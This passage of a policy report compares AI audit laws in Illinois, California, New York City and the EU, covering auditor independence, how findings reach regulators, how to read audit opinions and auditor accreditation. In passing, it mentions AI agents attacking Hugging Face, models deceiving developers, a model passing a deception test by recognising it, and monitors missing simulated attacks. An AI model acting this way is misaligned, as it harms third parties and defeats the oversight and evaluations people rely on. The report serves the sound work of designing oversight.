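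Legislators had earlier planned stricter limits on moves between auditors and the companies they audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a version that barred an auditor from joining the auditee for a year after an audit, and from auditing any company that had employed her in the year before. California law unusually restricts contracts that stop people from changing jobs, and an early draft had to override it expressly. Under the final act, an auditor can start negotiating a job with the developer within days of signing her report, and she may well have had that job in mind while writing it.

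The act gives auditors no right of access, but an auditor's report must state what she did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access she had. For example, a developer can refuse to show her its alarm records, but she must record the gap. If she breaks the rules, the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. It can also remove her from the register, after giving her a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

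### New York City and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Its rules exclude any auditor who is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor also cannot work for the employer or vendor, or have a direct financial interest or a material indirect one in either. These independence criteria are clear, and the audit they apply to is narrow, mainly comparing how a tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

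Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audits cover how platforms handle risks from their recommendation systems, though the law is not specific to AI. An audit firm must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give auditors its relevant data, let them into its premises and answer their questions, and it may not try to unduly influence them.

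Under the EU AI Act, many providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. Whether a provider needs an outside body depends on what the system does:

- **Biometric systems**, such as remote face recognition, need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied the relevant European standards or specifications. A provider that has applied them may choose to assess itself.
- **The other sensitive uses on the act's list**, including hiring, education and credit scoring, need no notified body. The provider checks its own quality management, design and documents against the act, then declares that the system conforms.
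- **AI in products that already have their own safety laws**, such as medical devices, goes through the procedure in those laws, which often involves a notified body.

This arrangement does not cover general-purpose models, which the AI Office supervises directly. When a biometric system that needs outside assessment is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority assesses it in place of a notified body.

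A vendor of hiring software may need an outside auditor to sell in New York but not in Paris. The European requirements are much broader, covering accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight as well as bias, but the vendor decides for itself whether it has met them.

The rules for notified bodies have applied since August 2025. The duties on providers of high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but European standards were late and the EU postponed both dates. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

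### The tests side by side

| Test | Illinois, SB 315 | California, AB 1405 | New York City, Local Law 144 | EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | EU AI Act, notified bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | Neither side may have one in the other | None likely to impair independence | No direct or material indirect interest in employer or vendor | No conflict of interest with the platform or connected companies | Independent of the provider, its competitors and others with an economic interest in the system |
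| Contingent fees | Banned | No express ban | No express ban | Banned | No express ban |
| Self-review | No express rule | Banned for work the auditor materially designed, built or ran | Banned for anyone ever involved with the tool | No related non-audit services within 12 months | No direct part in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI, and no conflicting consultancy |
| Job offers | No rule | No job talks during the audit | No employment by employer or vendor during the audit | No express rule | No express rule |
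| Cooling-off period | None | 12 months for staff who had a material role in the subject | None | 12 months before and after, for related services | No fixed period |
| Disclosure of conflicts | In the report, for all personnel | No express duty | No express duty | Declaration of interests in the report | Documented procedures for impartiality |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, under security limits | No right, but the report must state gaps | No right | Relevant data, premises and answers to questions | Documents and relevant data, and the model itself as a last resort |

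The Digital Services Act has the most complete rules, and several of them resemble those for financial auditors. Illinois gives auditors better access than California does but has weaker rules on conflicts of interest, so an audit that had to satisfy both states would have to meet stricter requirements than either state imposes alone.

All five laws generally let the organization being audited choose and pay its own auditor. In Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own auditors, false reporting was widespread despite rules on auditor certification and rotation. Legal tests of independence can exclude an auditor with an obvious conflict of interest, but they do little about an auditor's wish to be hired again.

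### A worked case

Suppose that in March 2029 a frontier developer in San Francisco hires a registered audit firm to check its compliance with both states' laws. The firm charges a fixed fee. Last year it designed the developer's process for detecting and responding to safety incidents. Its lead auditor owns shares in the developer, and one member of her team worked for the developer until eight months ago.

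The fixed fee is lawful in both states. Illinois forbids only payment that depends on the result, and California accepts reasonable compensation.

If the firm played a material part in designing the incident process, it is disqualified in California. Disclosing that work or assigning a different team would not help, because the ban applies to the firm as well as to the people who did the work. The firm might satisfy California by leaving the process out of its audit and letting a competitor examine it, but Illinois requires an audit of the whole section, which includes the developer's framework for handling incidents. The Illinois act refers to "a third party", and it is unclear whether two firms could share the audit.

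In Illinois the firm might be able to audit its own design. The act has no express rule against self-review, and a fee that the developer has already paid is not an obvious financial interest. If the developer still owed the firm money, or paid it a yearly licence fee for the process, the answer might be different. The attorney general could also argue that an audit of one's own work is not "independent". That is a natural reading of the word, but no court has ruled on it. The firm would at least have to disclose the conflict in its report.

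The lead auditor's shares are almost certainly a disqualifying interest in California, unless the stake is trivial, such as a small index fund holding. The firm could replace her, or she could sell the shares before the audit starts.

The Illinois act is less clear about a lead auditor who owns shares in the developer. Its ban applies if "the third party", meaning the audit firm, has a financial interest in the developer. If the lead auditor owned the firm, her shares would probably count as the firm's interest. If she is an employee, a lawyer could argue that they don't count, because the act separately requires the report to disclose conflicts among "any personnel", which suggests that legislators expected some staff to have conflicts without disqualifying the firm. The opposing argument is that banning the firm from owning shares achieves little if the person who signs the report can own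 them. Given this uncertainty, a careful developer would insist on a different lead auditor.

In California, the firm can't yet use the recent employee if she had a material role in what it is auditing, such as running safety tests, because she left only eight months ago and the law requires a gap of 12. It could use her in four months. If she worked in payroll, she can join the audit now. Either way, any shares she kept from her old job would raise the same question as the lead auditor's. Illinois has no cooling-off period, so the firm would only need to disclose her past job there, if it counts as a conflict of interest.

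The firm therefore cannot do the full audit in California, regardless of who is on the team. In Illinois, it might lawfully do the full audit with the same lead auditor if it lists its conflicts of interest in the report.

### Licensed accountants and audit firms' employees

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence tests if they follow California's accountancy law and the ethics code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It also treats these accountants as meeting its requirements for report contents, as long as the report covers the same subject matter. They still have to register and keep their records for ten years.

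The exemption probably wouldn't help the firm in the worked case. The accountants' code generally forbids members of an audit team to own shares in the client, and it treats responsibility for designing a client's internal controls as a threat to independence that safeguards cannot remove. On these points, the exemption mainly changes who enforces the rules. If the Government Operations Agency decides that an accountant has broken the act, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The board has long disciplined accountants but presumably has little experience judging whether one understood a test for deception in an AI model.

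The exemption may matter more later, because the agency can adopt further standards on independence and competence, and accountants who follow their profession's rules would be deemed to meet those too. If California required auditors to wait a year before taking jobs with companies they had audited, the rule might bind a specialist such as METR but not a large accounting firm.

AB 1405 also protects people who work for registered auditors, including accountants. A junior analyst might see a partner delete a serious finding after a call from the client. If she has reasonable cause to believe that the firm has broken the act, the firm may not stop her from telling the attorney general, the state's Labor Commissioner or the agency, whether through her employment contract or otherwise, and may not punish her for doing so. This protection covers only the auditor's own breaches and only reports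 to those three recipients. If she warned the developer's directors or a journalist instead, she would have to rely on other laws.

Industry groups including TechNet objected that existing law already protected such employees, and that a second set of rules could confuse them. They cited the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, and section 1102.5 of California's labour code. Sarbanes-Oxley is mainly about fraud on shareholders and would rarely help an AI auditor. Section 1102.5 does overlap with AB 1405, because it already covers reports of suspected illegality to the government. AB 1405 adds a dedicated reporting channel, and a firm that retaliates could lose its registration and therefore its right to do covered audits.

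### The objection that standards and auditors are lacking

NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) calls the bill's audit requirement impossible to meet. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, told legislators that frontier AI safety had no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods, yet companies would be penalised for failing to get an audit. It asked legislators to remove the requirement, or to commission a study first and delay the audits until those standards, auditors and methods existed.

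NetChoice is largely right about standards. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the accounting standards by that name were written for financial statements. Illinois also has no system for certifying AI auditors. California handled the same problem more carefully by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

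Much of the work is ordinary checking, so the audits aren't necessarily impossible. If a developer's framework promises that directors will see test results five days before a launch, an auditor can compare the dates on the emails. NetChoice also complained that no auditor could decide what counts as an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, but the enacted law doesn't include that test. The objection is stronger where the auditor must judge whether a developer's statements about catastrophic risk were misleading. If the developer has called a model's risk "very low", the auditor must form a view of the risk, and two competent auditors might disagree.

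The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations made a similar case against AB 1405. They called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The groups wanted auditors to be certified professionals who face consequences for misconduct, have a duty of confidentiality and follow clear standards. The committee's staff replied that this showed the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what rules. Sen. McNerney's office presented AB 1405 and his SB 813, which deals with standards, as a joint attempt to build one.

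That reply is fair but incomplete. A group that opposes audits because nobody regulates auditors is in a weak position when it also opposes a bill to regulate them. AB 1405 meets some of the Chamber's conditions, since the agency can remove auditors from the register for misconduct. But the 2025 version strictly limited what auditors could disclose about a client, and the enacted text has no such limits, so the Chamber ended up with less protection for confidentiality.

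There is also some evidence that requiring audits leads firms to offer them. Legislative staff noted in 2025 that firms such as Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and BABL already audited AI, largely because of New York City's law on hiring tools. But auditing a frontier developer takes scarcer skills and far more sensitive evidence than auditing hiring tools, which mostly takes statistics and an employer's records. The New York example therefore supports California's general register better than Illinois's deadline.

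The companies subject to audit in Illinois seem less worried than the associations. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315, and Anthropic also supported AB 1405. Their support is partly self-interested, since they can afford audits more easily than smaller rivals can, but they are unlikely to have endorsed a duty they expected to be impossible to meet.

Illinois's first audits come a year before California's register has to open, and until then developers will largely decide whether their auditors are competent. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. Trial audits would be a cheap way to find out which parts of the job lack usable standards, provided developers shared what they learned.

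## How findings reach regulators and what regulators do with them

An auditor can establish that a developer has broken a promise, but enforcing the promise takes an official who has seen enough of the audit report to act and has the power to do so. In Gujarat, honest audits mainly changed the behavior of plants that already had reason to fear the regulator. AI laws differ widely in what information officials receive and what they can do with it.

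| Law | What officials receive | When | The auditor's own route to officials | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | A redacted report from the developer | Within 30 days of the developer receiving it | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU Digital Services Act | The complete report and the platform's response to it | Without undue delay | The Commission can question her | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
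| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer's report on its model, with any available outside evaluations | By the time the model goes on the market | None, unless the Commission appoints her | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Nothing, because the employer posts a summary on a website | Before the employer uses the tool | None | $1,500 per violation per day |

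### Illinois's redacted reports

Under Illinois's SB 315, the auditor reports to the developer. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

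Both offices may request access to the report, but only "with redactions", so they have no right to the full version. The developer may remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. An official might therefore read that a monitor missed some simulated attacks, find the number redacted on security grounds, and have to rely on the developer's claim that disclosing it would be dangerous.

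Another section of the act is hard to reconcile with this, because it exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers held by the state from public records requests. Legislators may have been thinking of full copies that a developer volunteers or that the attorney general obtains in a lawsuit. The exemption would let the state keep the full report secret, which weakens the case for withholding it from officials. Officials could also read the report on the developer's premises, as the auditor may have to, which would address developers' reasonable worry about hackers breaking into a state agency.

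The auditor has no channel of her own for reporting findings to the state. The developer can bind her to confidentiality, and the act's whistleblower section protects the developer's staff but not the auditor's. Anyone may report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but a monitoring gap that hasn't yet hurt anyone wouldn't qualify. The term covers events such as a death caused by loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

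Financial auditors in the United States have had a better route to the regulator since 1995. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act and managers fail to deal with it, she must tell the board, which then has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board doesn't, she must send the SEC her own report. Britain went further with banks after the fraudulent bank BCCI collapsed in 1991, turning the auditor's right to warn the regulator into a duty. Illinois could add a similar rule limited to serious findings.

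Another weakness is that the act sets no deadline for finishing the report, and the 30 days begin only when the developer receives it. A developer could delay a March finding until October by disputing drafts, and may have replaced the model by then.

Once a report arrives, the attorney general can sue for a penalty. A developer that breaks its own safety framework commits a violation in itself, so an honest account of a serious deviation would give the attorney general much of what is needed to prove a case. The developer will know this when it argues with the auditor over whether the deviation was material. The act doesn't expressly let either office order a repair or stop a release.

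Illinois might also stop receiving audit reports. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes a provision that lets developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead of the Illinois law, once the state has designated one. Congress hasn't passed such a law, but if it did and Illinois designated it, the reports might go only to federal officials.

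Illinois modelled much of its act on California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the idea behind SB 53 as having companies design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. In Illinois, the verification will rest on an auditor whom the developer hires and a report that the developer edits. Large developers must pay fees that cover the cost of administering the act, so the state can at least afford some staff of its own. The audit duty begins in 2028, so nobody yet knows how heavily developers will redact the reports or how closely officials will read them.

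### The Digital Services Act

Under the Digital Services Act, a very large platform must send the complete audit report to the European Commission and to the regulator in its home country. It must also publish a version within three months, but it can remove confidential information from that version.

The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless it is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt an implementation report, which sets out what it will do about each recommendation. If it rejects a recommendation, it must justify that and describe what it will do instead. The Commission gets both the auditor's view and the platform's answer, so it can see where they disagree.

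The Commission can then demand information, inspect the platform's offices and require explanations of its algorithms. It can also question the audit firm. It can accept binding commitments, order temporary measures in urgent cases, and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, compared with $1 million for a first penalty in Illinois.

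The Commission designated the first 19 platforms and search engines in April 2023, and their first audit reports appeared in late 2024. Several recorded failures to comply, so the auditors weren't approving everything, even though the platforms had chosen and paid them. But the number of negative opinions is a poor measure of how bad the failures were, because under the Commission's audit rules a negative conclusion on a single duty makes the whole opinion negative. A platform with a gap in its archive of advertisements gets the same overall result as one that ignores reports of illegal content.

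The Commission opened its first cases before any platform had published an audit, so audits did not prompt them. It began investigating X in December 2023, TikTok in February 2024 and AliExpress in March 2024, and announced its preliminary findings against X in July 2024. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over the same three matters covered in those findings: misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. X's auditor may have supplied supporting detail, but the Commission had already identified the problems.

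This is partly because the Commission could open cases a year before the first audits were due. Later cases are a fairer test of whether audits influence enforcement. If they do, some investigations should begin with a negative audit opinion, or with a recommendation that a platform has ignored two years in a row.

### General-purpose models in the European Union

Findings about frontier models reach EU officials through the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Both companies must still comply with the act.

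Signatories with the most capable models agree to use independent external evaluators as well as their own. They can skip the external evaluators if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The developer must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time the model goes on the European market. The developer may redact only what national security law requires. It attaches any available reports from external evaluators, who still decide whether to publish them.

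A developer has to give the EU's AI Office an evaluator's report only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. Developers often draft the contracts that set those obligations, so a developer could include a confidentiality clause and later cite it to withhold all or part of the report. An evaluator could prevent this by insisting on a clause that lets the office see everything she writes. The report also arrives too late for the office to examine it before release, and the AI Act doesn't require the office's approval for a release.

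The AI Office's enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself, if necessary through the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing, who then work for the regulator rather than the developer. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

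The AI Office has had these powers for four months, which is too short for a contested case to have reached a fine, so there is almost no record to judge. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a few weeks before the powers took effect. Even now, the AI Office might struggle to penalise a developer over an internal model that the developer had never put on the European market. Outside investigators have recently found some of the most worrying behaviour in internal models.

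### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced an AI audit law for longer than any other regulator, but its record is poor. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) outlined for audit firms what employers must do, shortly before enforcement began. Employers must get a yearly bias audit of their hiring tool, tell candidates that the tool is in use, and post a summary of the audit's results online. They don't file the summary with the city.

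The summary gives an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.2 and still comply, although a rejected applicant might use the figure in a discrimination claim. Publishing a bad result is therefore legally riskier than deciding that the law doesn't apply.

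Many employers may have decided exactly that. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgement. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify, and an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is hiding an audit. Researchers who searched more widely had found 116 published audits by early November 2024.

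In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

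DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of them concerning the quality of the audit or the independence of the auditor. DCWP had not used its workbook for such reviews or the help available from the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published something, so the sample left out employers that had ignored the law completely.

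DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources led it to rely mainly on complaints. The first claim is unconvincing, because an agency that waits for complaints, and whose hotline loses most of them, would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the possible violations that the Comptroller had identified.

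The agency has since changed a good deal. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) reported in April that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, had previously run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. By November, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), DCWP had more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and algorithmic decisions were among its priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

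These changes make stronger enforcement of Local Law 144 possible but don't guarantee it, because DCWP has many other targets, including hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The law firms predicting a tougher approach also sell advice on how to respond to one, so they have a financial interest in the prediction. Better evidence would be cases against employers whose audits are faulty or missing, and a repeat of the 32-company review in which the city, this time, found most of the problems an outside reviewer found.

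### How to read an audit opinion

Regulators that do receive reports need to know how far they can rely on an auditor's opinion. Financial auditing has established terms for this. A clean opinion means the auditor found no material problem. A qualified opinion means the accounts are sound except for something she describes, and an adverse opinion means they are seriously wrong as a whole. If she couldn't get enough evidence to judge, and what she missed might matter a great deal, she gives no opinion, which accountants call a disclaimer.

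A clean report should be more reassuring the more likely the auditor was to report a problem if there was one. In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 20 have a serious fault in their controls. If auditors find and report 90% of these faults, 82 developers get clean reports, and two of them (2.4%) have a fault. If auditors report 30%, 94 developers get clean reports, and 14 of them (about 15%) have a fault. Because the reports could be worded identically in both cases, a regulator can tell the difference only by finding out what the auditor examined, what she could have detected and who chose her.

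A clean report may also answer the wrong question. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, describes a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. Combining different jobs is one way that could happen, as these invented figures for a single tool show:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
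|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse work | 50 of 100 | 100 of 300 | 0.67 |
| Engineering | 60 of 300 | 10 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs together | 110 of 400 | 110 of 400 | 1.00 |

The tool favours men in both jobs, but the combined result looks perfectly fair because most of the women applied for the job that was easier to get. A regulator who asked for the figures by job would see the problem at once. Frontier models pose a harder version of this problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends. A model might pass a test for deception because it is honest or because it recognised the test.

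Qualified reports are often the most useful. They identify a specific fault and show that the auditor was willing to put it in writing. The regulator can ask how serious the fault is, when the company will fix it and whether last year's report described the same one. Fining companies for every qualification would lead them to look for auditors who never write any, but ignoring qualifications would be just as bad. A sensible policy is to give the company a set period to fix the fault, and to penalise it if the fault is still there in the next report or if its managers knew about the fault and concealed it.

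When an auditor gives no opinion, the regulator should first find out why. If the developer refused to hand over its logs, the regulator should investigate. If the auditor ran out of time, another audit is needed. If there is no reliable way to measure what the law requires, the remedy is a better test or a clearer rule. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that obstructs its auditor breaks the law. Illinois's act also requires that auditors get access, but it doesn't list refusal among the violations it penalizes. The attorney general would therefore have to argue that an audit done without the necessary evidence doesn't meet the act's audit requirement.

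Regulators should never count an auditor's refusal to give an opinion as a pass. If they did, a developer with something to hide would do better to withhold the evidence than to let the auditor see it and write an adverse report.

### Whether reporting to regulators makes companies less candid

A common objection to sending findings to regulators is that companies will avoid producing them. Engineers who expect officials to read their messages may write fewer of them, and lawyers may narrow the audit or keep the auditor away from anyone likely to speak freely. As a result, a regulator that receives every report could learn less than it did before.

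Aviation offers the best evidence that this can happen. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but other airlines never heard about the incident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a national system for reporting such incidents. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports.

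NASA removes names and other identifying details from reports before sharing what it learns. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

Denmark provides something closer to a before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment if they reported their mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The same law made reporting compulsory, so the promise can't explain the whole increase. But compulsory reporting alone would probably have done little if controllers still expected to be punished for the mistakes they reported.

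Aviation regulators get this information without giving up their other powers. The FAA still inspects and fines airlines. The protection is for individuals who admit honest mistakes, most of which would otherwise have stayed unknown. An AI audit report, by contrast, is usually about a company's controls, which the law may already require. The comparison with the pilot fits an engineer who admits that she misread an alarm, but not a developer that knowingly leaves its agents unmonitored.

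Extending leniency to companies is riskier. The FAA also has a programme that waives fines for airlines that disclose their own violations, provided they stop and fix them. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then kept flying them, with the knowledge of an FAA supervisor who was friendly with the airline. The disclosure helped protect Southwest from the consequences for a time, but two of the FAA's own inspectors exposed the arrangement, and the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

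Evidence from environmental regulation suggests that companies can disclose more when they fear the regulator. In 2008, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel published a study of an American programme that reduced penalties for companies that reported their own violations. They found that facilities were more likely to come forward if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, or if they had immunity for what they disclosed. Facilities under scrutiny may have had more violations to report, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that companies are candid only when regulators stay away.

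Findings can be reported to a regulator without being made public. American bank examiners see almost everything inside a bank, but the law keeps their findings confidential, partly so that bankers will speak freely. This confidentiality also prevents outsiders from seeing when examiners are slow to act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and its depositors knew about none of them. The examiners had recognised many of the bank's weaknesses but were slow to force it to fix them.

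For AI, the candour objection is strongest against passing everything from voluntary investigations to officials. METR could examine the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI invited it in, and a developer that expected every note to reach a prosecutor might not invite investigators in next time. The objection is much weaker where the law requires an audit, because the developer can't refuse to take part. It can still be unhelpful, but that is a poor strategy if the auditor reports obstruction directly to officials.

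Researchers who explain a model to an auditor may fear their employer more than any regulator, especially since the dismissals at OpenAI. Keeping the full report from officials does not protect them from their employer. Removing their names from interview notes would help more, as would a rule against the regulator or the company punishing people for honest mistakes they report promptly.

A law could combine these protections with full access for officials. The regulator would receive the unredacted report and could question the auditor, but the public version would omit the names of junior staff and details useful to attackers. A company would get time to repair a fault that it disclosed, and would lose that leniency if it carried on without fixing the fault, as Southwest did. To avoid a failure like the one at Silicon Valley Bank, the regulator could publish how many serious findings each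 developer has left open and for how long.

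## How auditors are approved and checked

A regulator that reads an audit report has to decide how far to trust the auditor. In Gujarat, back-checks on auditors' readings helped the regulator decide. Most regulators rely instead on registration, accreditation, licensing or inspection, and they learn something different from each.

| Check | What it establishes | Who does it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
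| Registration | Who offers audits and what they disclose about themselves | A government agency, as under California's AB 1405 | Whether the auditor is any good |
| Accreditation | That a firm has competent staff and impartial procedures | A recognised accreditation body, such as Britain's UKAS | A poor audit by a firm with good procedures |
| Licensing | That a firm meets the legal conditions for doing the work | A government, as a federal bill proposes for IVOs | A firm that gets worse after it has its licence |
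| Inspection | Whether particular finished audits had enough evidence behind them | A public inspectorate, such as the one for US financial auditors | Audits that the inspectors didn't choose |

A firm that audits hiring tools could register by filling in a form and gain accreditation because its manuals are excellent, but still send a trainee who copies the vendor's figures into the report. Someone would have to review the file on that audit to discover the copying.

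### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

Certification bodies check whether a company's procedures for managing AI meet ISO/IEC 42001. Since July 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for these bodies. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers bodies that certify management systems of all kinds, and adds requirements specific to AI, such as what auditors must know about the technology and how much time they should spend on an audit.

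Most of the rules on independence come from the older standard. A certification body may not sell advice on management systems. If it has carried out a client's internal audits, it normally has to wait two years before certifying that client. The people who audit a client can't also decide whether to grant the certificate. A certificate lasts three years, and the auditors return every year in between.

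An accreditation body checks that certifiers follow these rules by visiting their offices, reading their files and watching some of their auditors at work. That is more than a register does, but the accreditation body usually depends on fees from the certifiers it assesses. Britain and each European Union country have a single national accreditation body, so a certifier can't choose a more lenient one at home. In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete.

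Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, the firm that Desai runs. Schellman already had American accreditation, but Schellman's accreditors had to work without the final AI-specific requirements because ISO/IEC 42006 was not published until six months later.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade three aspects of independence and find that ISO/IEC 42006 covers only one of them, who controls the auditor. A certification body could therefore meet the standard and still use the client's own model to read the client's logs.

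### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

When Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025, about 500 firms in the country sold some form of AI assurance, and customers had no reliable way to tell the good ones from the bad. The department considered certifying individual professionals, certifying their methods, and accrediting firms. It preferred to start with individuals, because accreditors need settled standards to apply and AI assurance has few.

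The plan brings professional bodies, standards organisations and others together to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assurance work requires. These could later support a formal scheme for certifying or registering professionals. The government also promised to set up an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and to examine what information assessors need from the companies they assess.

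This order makes sense if the main problem is incompetence, because a professional body can set exams and expel members who cheat. But it can do little for an honest member whose client refuses to show her the logs, and a voluntary code doesn't bind anyone who hasn't adopted it. Arthur Andersen's accountants approved Enron's accounts even though they belonged to a mature profession with exams, licences and an ethics code.

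### State schemes for approving IVOs

California has chosen to approve organisations under SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Some older commentary, including Weil's, says the bill failed. Weil also wrote that it would have protected developers from lawsuits. The final law dropped that protection and kept the rest of the scheme in a much weaker form.

The first version of SB 813 to deal with AI gave developers a complete defence in some injury and property damage cases if an approved body had certified the model. Legislators softened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut. The enacted SB 813 states only that an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case. A developer can therefore use a clean audit report as evidence, but a victim can still argue, for example, that the auditor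 never tested the feature that caused the harm.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state's Government Operations Agency then has a year to write criteria for designating IVOs. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and these must take account of misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and weak cybersecurity.

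No developer has to hire an IVO, so designation works mainly as a recommendation of the auditor. The scheme is weaker after designation. Each IVO sends the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, funding and governance, and may redact trade secrets and security details. The act does not tell the agency to examine any finished audits, so an IVO that described its methods accurately but applied them carelessly could keep its designation for years.

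A June 2026 version of the bill, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have created a seven-member commission that included the attorney general, the president of the state's accountancy board and two representatives of AI businesses. The commission would have written one standard for minimum legal compliance and a stricter one for systems that go well beyond it. An earlier draft would also have let the state charge applicants for the cost of overseeing them. The final act has neither the commission nor the fees, so the quality of oversight will depend on how much money and attention an existing agency can spare.

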